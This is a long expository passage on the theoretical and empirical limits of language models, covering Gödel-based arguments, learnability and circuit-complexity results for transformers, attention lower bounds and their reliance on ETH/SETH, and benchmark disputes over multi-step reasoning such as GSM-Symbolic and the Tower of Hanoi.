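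The halting theorem rules out a program that answers every halting question correctly, but it allows one that avoids error by leaving some questions open. Such a program could run the program in question for a million steps, report that it stops if it does, and otherwise answer "don't know". It would never make a false statement, but however much engineers improved it, it would still decline some questions that have an answer. Whether "don't know" counts as a failure depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues allow one right answer per question, while Suzuki and colleagues allow several. For example, when asked about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, Suzuki and colleagues accept the reply that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

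None of these proofs depends on neural networks or next-token prediction, so the same limit applies to people if brains are computable. Anyone who claims that the limit applies to machines but not to people must argue that human thought is not computable, usually starting from Gödel's theorem.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct a statement G, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. This would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

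The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can therefore be equivalent to a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the mathematical statements that some human mathematician can establish. These statements make up a formal system F.
2. F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G.
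4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

Step 1 idealizes the mathematician, who will prove only finitely many things in a finite life, but most critics do not object to this. Step 3 is a theorem. The problem is step 4, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Since F is assumed to capture everything the mathematician can establish, the mathematician would have to establish their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a mathematician equivalent to F cannot do so either. Insisting that they can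 assumes from the start that they are not a machine. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, and it is still the standard one.

Lucas answered that people drop a belief when they find it leads to a contradiction, which an inconsistent formal system does not do. Penrose held that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that the argument is about the ideal they are correcting towards. Neither answer is enough for step 4, because correcting the contradictions one has found does not show that none remain. Gottlob Frege believed his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. A program can also revise its axioms. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that even if people are consistent and know it, the most that follows is that a person cannot both be a machine and know which machine.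 This would not be very surprising, because a program equivalent to a mathematician's brain would presumably be too complicated for the mathematician to recognize.

Language models fit step 2 poorly in any case, because they often contradict themselves. Gödel's theorem does not limit the statements that an inconsistent reasoner might produce. Turing remarked in 1947 that such theorems imply nothing about how intelligent a machine could be if it made no claim to be infallible.

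Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies the direct form of the argument as a claim that no Turing machine could produce human-level language. Guerzhoy describes Penrose as proposing that human thought may be computation in some sense, but not the sort a Turing machine can carry out. This would require a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. Penrose has looked for one in quantum effects, but no experiment has established that it exists. If it did, it would place a hard limit on all digital computers, not just those running language models.

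### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, take the opposite view of the mind. They grant that human thought is computation, so that a program equivalent to a person is possible in principle. Their claim is that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

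They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free data on human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A situation s is a string of n bits, which might encode a room and a remark somebody has just made. A behaviour is another string of bits. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of situation and behaviour as the available time allows from a probability distribution D. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, the subset Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

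Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random choice. If, in every situation, 20 out of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, A has to choose one of those 20 slightly more than 20% of the time. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The search may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

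Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can do even this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of n. Their proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast way of solving it would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

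Now suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beats chance, the labels are predictable, and if repeated attempts all fail to beat chance, they almost certainly aren't. Ingenia's method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible.

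The procedure makes random choices and has a small chance of error, so the proof has to assume that no fast algorithm of this kind solves NP-hard problems, which complexity theorists write as NP ⊄ BPP. Most of them believe this, but nobody has proved it, so the limit would be conditional even if the rest of the proof worked. Guerzhoy names NP ⊄ BPP, along with P ≠ NP, as an assumption behind arguments of this type.

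Van Rooij and colleagues write that an AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however well they do in tests. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

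*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* identifies the flaw as a change in the meaning of D. The problem statement defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof uses whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those other distributions, and so not solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does establish that no fast method learns every such distribution, but computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s. As a simpler example than the ImageNet comparison, the same reasoning implies that a program could not learn to tell whether the average brightness of a picture is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is plainly easy.

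The switch also undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the engineer's job easier, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the job is easier overall than the real task.

Van Rooij has replied to such criticism that D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it. *Barriers* argues that this restriction is too weak. The restriction allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, for example, and nobody has shown that people naturally behave like that. Human behaviour is highly structured; chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves.

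A more promising repair would start from the fact that people can carry out some algorithms whose output is very hard to predict. But people do long calculations on paper, and a learner given the working may find the task much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could predict the output, and that has no bearing on intelligence. Any repair would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behaviour, as those of convolutional networks suit photographs. None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, as *Barriers* acknowledges. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, and their 2026 article in a psychology journal, listed by Radboud University as *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, again presents AI systems as decoys.

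Another difficulty is that the theorem sets a low bar. Language models predict what people will write next far better than chance, even after passages thousands of words long, so for written text they seem to do what the theorem is supposed to show is infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only a small part of human behaviour, or that the computation becomes infeasible only in more complex situations. Both answers would need evidence about human behaviour in particular, which the proof does not contain.

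Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. This argument gives good reason to doubt the headline claim of van Rooij and colleagues, that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is weaker against their formal problem, because evolution never had to copy the behaviour of an existing species from samples. An engineer who wants general intelligence doesn't have to either, unless AGI is defined to require behaving like a person as well as matching one in ability.

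## What a transformer can compute

The halting theorem applies to every program, so it gives no reason to think language models are worse off than other software. Other results start from the transformer's design, particularly the fact that every token passes through the same number of layers. They are much more specific about which problems a model can solve, but several rest on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 AI systems showed that some widely used assumptions of this kind are false.

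### One pass through the network

Within a layer, a computer can work on all positions at once, because each position needs only vectors from the layer below. The layers have to run in order, so a model with 100 layers goes through 100 rounds of computation to produce a token, whether the prompt has fifty tokens or half a million. A longer prompt only adds more parallel work to each round.

It is tempting to think that the model gets extra steps while it reads, one for each token. It doesn't, because position 500 in layer 3 can draw only on the layer-2 vectors of earlier positions, never on their finished results. (Some critics see this as an obstacle to learning from a textbook.)

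William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned the observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), using circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates that take in bits and put out one bit each. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving a problem in general takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems for which some family meets three conditions:

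- The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, is the same for every n.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs.

With majority gates, a circuit can count, and therefore add, multiply, sort and take the averages that attention needs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have at most about log n bits, where n is the length of the prompt (log n is about 20 for a million tokens). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice, so the limit does not come from coarse rounding.

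TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that a computer with enough processors could solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal see the TC⁰ bound as a consequence of the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at enormous scale, and they expect similar restrictions on any other network that developers can scale up as far.

Showing that a transformer cannot solve a problem also requires a proof that the problem is outside TC⁰, and few such proofs exist. The class NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs but lets the depth grow in proportion to log n. It contains TC⁰, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger, but nobody has proved this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still describes even larger classes as only "believed" to be more powerful than TC⁰. Some problems are certainly out of reach, such as evaluating logical formulas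 with long alternations of "for every" and "there is", because they need more memory than any problem in Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC⁰. But nobody knows an efficient program for those problems, so they are a poor test of transformers in particular.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups marked A to E stand in a row, and somebody swaps them two at a time. Swapping the first and second cups turns ABCDE into BACDE. Swapping the second and third then gives BCADE, and swapping the first and fifth gives ECADB. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would have produced CABDE instead of BCADE, so a network cannot find the answer by counting how often each swap occurs. Counting would be enough to determine whether a lamp is on after a thousand presses of its switch.

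David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can give the final order in one pass for lists of every length. This is a conditional limit. It does not apply to four objects, because their rearrangements, unlike those of five, break down into stages in which counting is enough.

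Because the theorem concerns lists "of every length", it does not by itself rule out a large model that can follow every list it could ever receive. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight swaps and ten for 1,024. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model could manage 40 rounds, enough for about a trillion swaps, which is far more than any context window holds.

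Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can follow the cups if its depth grows in proportion to log n. Given extra filler positions to work in, it can also determine whether one point in a network of one-way links is reachable from another. Each round of this second method doubles the maximum length of the connections found, so a round that starts with all connections of up to eight links ends with all connections of up to sixteen. Fixed depth is not enough for either problem, again assuming standard conjectures. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on tasks like the cups, the depth needed in practice was close to the theoretical figure.

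A model can gain depth without extra weights by running its layers several times before it produces a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many loops as the chain has steps. When the number of loops and steps grows only as log n, looped transformers can do strictly more.

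### What written steps add

A model with a chain of thought can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a shallow network can look up what to write. The number of rounds of computation grows with the length of the text the model writes.

Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how much this helps. In the table, n is again the input length. The last row comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

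| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory |
| In proportion to n | At least every problem of tracking a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

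Writing a logarithmic number of intermediate steps before answering, about ten for a list of 1,000 swaps, adds little to what a transformer can compute. That is not enough steps to determine whether one point can be reached from another through one-way links, unless the memory classes L and NL are equal, which would be surprising. A linear number of steps is enough to track cups through a list of swaps. The results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume a slight change in how the network normalizes its vectors.

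Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). They proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. Their transformers use numbers of constant precision, however long the input. Without written steps, such a model is weaker still and can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Researchers proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ does not contain parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and it does not contain the five cups problem either. A chain of thought therefore provably lets these models solve more problems, whether or not TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

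P includes sorting, finding shortest routes and solving systems of linear equations. With no limit on how much it writes, a model can compute anything another computer can, despite its fixed depth. The remaining limits, such as the halting problem, apply to all computers.

### How many steps a problem needs

The table would be misleading if some easy problems needed a very large number of steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* addresses this for a simplified kind of attention, in which each position reads only the best match instead of a weighted average. For parity, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the string. Roughly, this is because one can fix part of the input so that each written token depends on only a few of the remaining bits, while the right answer depends on all of them. For the other problems the paper studied,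 its lower bounds are within logarithmic factors of the number of steps the best known methods use.

These bounds do not strictly apply to ordinary attention, which can average across tokens, but a cruder bound does. When a model writes t tokens after a prompt of n tokens, it compares each new token with at most n + t others, so the total work grows roughly as (n + t)². If every method of solving a problem takes at least n⁴ operations, the model must therefore write about n² tokens to solve it, or a million for a prompt of 1,000.

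Writing out intermediate steps takes time and uses up the context window. A model following 1,000 swaps of the cups might write 6,000 tokens, which takes a minute at 100 tokens a second. Adding parallel hardware can't remove the wait, because each token depends on the one before. A lower bound on steps becomes a hard limit only when the number of tokens is capped below it. A person watching the cups also has to update their memory after every swap, so the need for steps isn't unique to language models.

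### What training finds

All these results concern which weights exist. Training might never find those weights, as happened when Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, is the standard example of a problem that a transformer can solve in principle but has trouble learning. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed weights that solve it by counting, for strings of any length, but ordinary training tends to fail on long strings. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). In a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit typically changes an average over the string by about a thousandth, but it must always reverse the answer. Some weights amplify that difference enough, but Hahn and Rofin proved that a small change to those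 weights ruins the solution, and that the tolerable change shrinks as the strings get longer. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to reach such weights and stay there. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros is much easier to learn, because a single bit rarely changes the answer.

A chain of thought removes the difficulty because the model writes down, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit.

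Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues studied a different obstacle in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They asked how many input tokens a learner must consider together to learn anything about the answer beyond what token counts reveal. In one task, the model must tell whether a shuffled list of links forms one large ring or two rings of half the size. A handful of links gives no clue, so training has no partial success to build on. Abbe and colleagues argue, from experiments and a proof that needs extra assumptions, that transformers cannot learn such tasks efficiently. Giving the model room to write out intermediate steps does not help unless it is also trained on suitable ones, and some kinds of steps fail on problems longer than those in training.

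Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki later proved a sharp version of this contrast for the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. A one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if the training objective includes intermediate parities, but training by small adjustments takes a very large number of updates without any supervision of intermediate results.

The obstacle is therefore soft, at least where somebody can supply the steps. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for supplied steps, but the model must sometimes succeed by chance before it can be rewarded. In the ring task, a model that guesses is right half the time whatever it writes, so rewards for bad reasoning would at first far outnumber those for good reasoning. One obvious remedy is to start with small rings.

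### The argument against agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, use complexity theory to argue that language models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity or check whether such tasks were done correctly. They reason that one pass over N tokens takes a number of operations that grows roughly as N², so a single pass cannot complete a task whose required operations grow as N³ once the input is long enough.

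The limit on computation in a single pass does not carry over to an agent, because an agent runs the network once for every token it writes, and its total computation grows with the length of the run. For example, multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices by the school method requires a million small multiplications. The answer has 10,000 entries, so the model needs at least 10,000 passes to write it down. Each pass compares the current position with the 20,000 or more tokens that hold the two matrices. That comes to at least 200 million comparisons for each attention head, even if the model writes no working.

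The results on chain of thought show that for every problem in P, some transformer can solve it with polynomially many steps. They therefore establish that transformers can do specific computations, not just a large amount of computation. These include matrix multiplication and every other task whose running time grows as a fixed power of N, as well as checking the results. An agent that can run code can do these tasks without writing out the steps.

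A defender could reply that agents have token budgets, and that a budget set in advance does cap the complexity of what they can do. This is true, but it describes a soft limit, which a larger budget raises. The defender could also point to the exponentially expensive tasks on Xu and colleagues' list, but those are hard for any computer and for people as well. The argument of Sikka and Sikka does hold for a model that must answer at once with a single word, which is not how agents work. (Whether models reliably carry out long procedures that they could in principle perform is a question for experiments, including the well-known ones with puzzles.)

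### The cost of attention

Attention takes a lot of computation because the model compares each position's query with the keys of all earlier positions. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per attention head, or half a trillion for a million tokens. A method that gave nearly the same result with far less computation would make very long contexts practical.

*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that attention can be approximated quickly and accurately when the entries of the queries and keys are small, but probably not when they are larger. The paper assumes that each query and key has about log n entries, all between −B and B, where n is the number of tokens. If B grows more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. If B is about √log n or more, no algorithm can achieve that accuracy in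 "truly subquadratic" time, meaning time n^(2−q) for some fixed q > 0, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, reports that entries in real models are rarely as small as the fast algorithm requires.

k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Each clause lists at most k conditions, each requiring one variable to be true or false, and holds if at least one condition is met. Trying all assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that no method is much faster when k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0, there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. The weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that even 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0.

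SETH is linked to attention by a problem about vectors. We split the variables into two halves and list all N = 2^(n/2) assignments of each half. We then turn each half-assignment into a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. A pair of half-assignments satisfies the whole formula exactly when no clause has a 1 in both vectors, which means the vectors are orthogonal. An algorithm that could find an orthogonal pair in N^1.9 steps could therefore solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, contrary to SETH. Further reductions lead from finding orthogonal pairs to finding pairs that are approximately closest together, and then to computing attention. Attention gives the most weight to the closest pairs of queries and keys, so a fast method for computing it would find the close pair.

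Alman and Song excluded only very accurate approximations, which left room for rough ones. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) extended the result to rough approximations, again assuming SETH. If all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always answers ½ is never wrong by more than ½. The paper showed that no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on every input. Even if the text is prepared in advance, for any polynomial amount of time, the time per new token must still grow almost in proportion to the text's length.

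Both bounds concern the worst possible input. Haverbeck and colleagues note that fast approximations can work well on typical text, and conclude that such methods must exploit some structure in the data. Even if the bounds held without any assumption, they would imply only that some long texts take a lot of computation to process exactly.

### The assumptions that fell

Complexity theorists often assume that the known methods for a few well-studied problems are nearly the best possible, and derive bounds on other problems from that assumption. One of these problems is 3SUM, which means deciding whether three of n given integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n². Another is all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which means finding the shortest route between every two points of a network. For a network of n points, the textbook method takes time proportional to n³.

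*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take time n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is negligible, since for a billion integers the lower exponent saves less than 2% before any overhead, but the assumptions had ruled out even a reduction this small in the exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces its writer's list, from two years earlier, of reasons to believe the assumptions. The reasons amount to many people having tried and failed to refute them, plus the writer's own opinion.

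None of the attention bounds above depends on 3SUM or APSP, but three weeks later SETH was refuted too. OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on 26 October, and Anthropic released its own the next day in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). For every fixed k, the new algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula in about 2 to the power n log log n / √log n steps. For large enough n, that exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts both ETH and SETH.

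These results, which Genewein and colleagues call "candidate refutations", are now established. Both companies formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it safe to assume that ETH "is toast" and pointed to simpler versions of the proof by two other researchers. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a self-contained, elementary 18-page proof by late November.

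Every lower bound that Haverbeck and colleagues compared therefore depends on a hypothesis that has failed, including their own, which was about a month old, and Alman and Song's. The fast algorithm for small entries is unaffected because it doesn't assume SETH. The lower bounds may still be true, since Fortnow notes that a hypothesis can fail without its consequences being false, and nobody has used the new k-SAT algorithms to speed up attention.

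The older Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot restore them, though *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a replacement for ETH. The hypothesis rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps and preserves many ETH-based bounds with a small loss in the exponent. But for the N = 2^(n/2) vectors in the argument above, it would exclude only running times too short even to read the vectors.

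A better replacement is the assumption that finding orthogonal vectors takes nearly N² steps, which was already part of the original argument. It could be true even though SETH is false. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams showed in 2019 that a truly subquadratic method for finding orthogonal vectors exists if and only if one exists for finding approximately closest pairs. The attention bounds that start from closest pairs can therefore probably be rebuilt on this assumption.

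It is uncertain whether the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the conjecture was still open in November and that the new algorithms are not known to help with it. Chukhin also proved, without any assumption, that fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need almost as many gates as exhaustive search when the vectors are somewhat longer than log N. But ordinary computers can do things that such circuits cannot, so this result does not prove the conjecture. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another assumption that had supported the difficulty of orthogonal vectors, also with a proof almost entirely by AI.

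OpenAI's algorithm changes little for anyone running a language model. Szeider calculated that the faster version is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The bounds on a single forward pass are also unchanged, because they depend on whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹, not on ETH or SETH.

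## Multi-step reasoning on unfamiliar problems

With enough written steps, some transformer can carry out any procedure a computer can, but this does not show what trained models do. Critics often say that trained models match patterns from their training data, so they can handle each piece of a problem in a familiar setting but fail when a new problem combines the same pieces differently. If that were true of every language model, it would rule out language models as AGI under nearly any definition, because tasks that nobody prepared for are mostly new combinations of familiar pieces.

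### The argument from systematic thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this criticism of neural networks in general, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They noted that human abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A system that builds sentences out of reusable symbols, with rules that apply to any symbol of the right kind, gets both abilities together. They argued that a neural network could learn either sentence without the other, because nothing in its design connects them. If a network does show the pattern, they argued, it must have implemented a symbol system, and the symbols explain its success.

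This argument shows that a network need not be systematic. It does not show that a network can't learn to be.

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus described training small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see such examples usually infer the rule "repeat the input" and apply it to odd numbers too. The networks got the last digit of odd numbers wrong because the connections to that digit had learned only to produce 0. Marcus concluded that such networks learn relations between particular values and lack rules about variables, such as "whatever x is, output x". Transformers, however, use the same weights at every position, and attention can copy a vector from one position to another whatever it contains. Marcus's result therefore does not carry over directly to transformers, and later researchers had to test language models separately.

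### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used three tasks whose size they could vary: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house with which pet, and a problem in which the model has to pick numbers from a list with the highest possible sum, without picking two that are next to each other in the list. From 3, 5, 4 it should pick 3 and 4, even though 5 is the largest. Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results, which let them check how often the same partial calculation had appeared in training.

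GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included written-out steps. Training long after the scores had levelled off did not help either, and cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them.

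The model also did better when its training data contained the partial calculations a problem needed. When the problem was to multiply a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues inferred that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen rather than following the procedure.

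That is a reasonable conclusion for GPT-3, although the link with frequency is weaker evidence than the faulty working, since people also do better at what they have practised. Dziri and colleagues went further and blamed the failures on generating one token at a time, which they thought step-by-step instructions could not overcome. Later models still generate one token at a time, yet the best of those in the *Sketchpad* tests got most twenty-digit products right, so the failures must have had more to do with GPT-3 and its training.

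### Altered word problems

High scores on a published test could come from having seen the questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions, and others with a remark that sounds relevant but has no effect on the answer. These are the accuracies of four of the 25 models:

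| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The drops in the second column are small, though they received a lot of attention. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that these drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. The extra conditions hurt the small models badly but hardly affected o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. So even in 2024, not every language model showed the decline with complexity.

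The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are harder to explain away. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the remark usually didn't help.

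The models subtracted the five smaller kiwis, though anyone thinking about kiwis would know that small ones still count. They were applying a familiar template to a question it did not fit, which is the behaviour the criticism predicts. Some children would probably make the same mistake, because remarks in school problems normally matter. Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and Mirzadeh and colleagues marked models wrong for leaving out the donated items.

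### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., June 2025), which uses puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes are stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution is to move the top n − 1 discs to the middle peg, move the largest disc to the third peg, and then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each added disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one more, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

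Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all of which reason in writing, on puzzles of increasing size. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

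*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test required models to list every move, at about ten tokens each, within a 64,000-token limit.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A model cannot list the solution for 15 discs within the allowance, however well it reasons, so failures at that size are not evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later removed every size above 12. But the objection does not explain the collapse at eight discs, where the list takes up 4% of the allowance. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early to save space, since one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would not produce wrong moves,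 though, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

Two later experiments support them on this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used a budget of 30,000 tokens, which no answer used up, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

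In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, and nearly all the attempts worked. Such a program needs little more than the three-part rule above. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is in the training data, so writing it shows nothing about understanding. They may be right, but the working programs do suggest that the models could find and state the rule, and that their difficulty was in applying it hundreds of times in a row.

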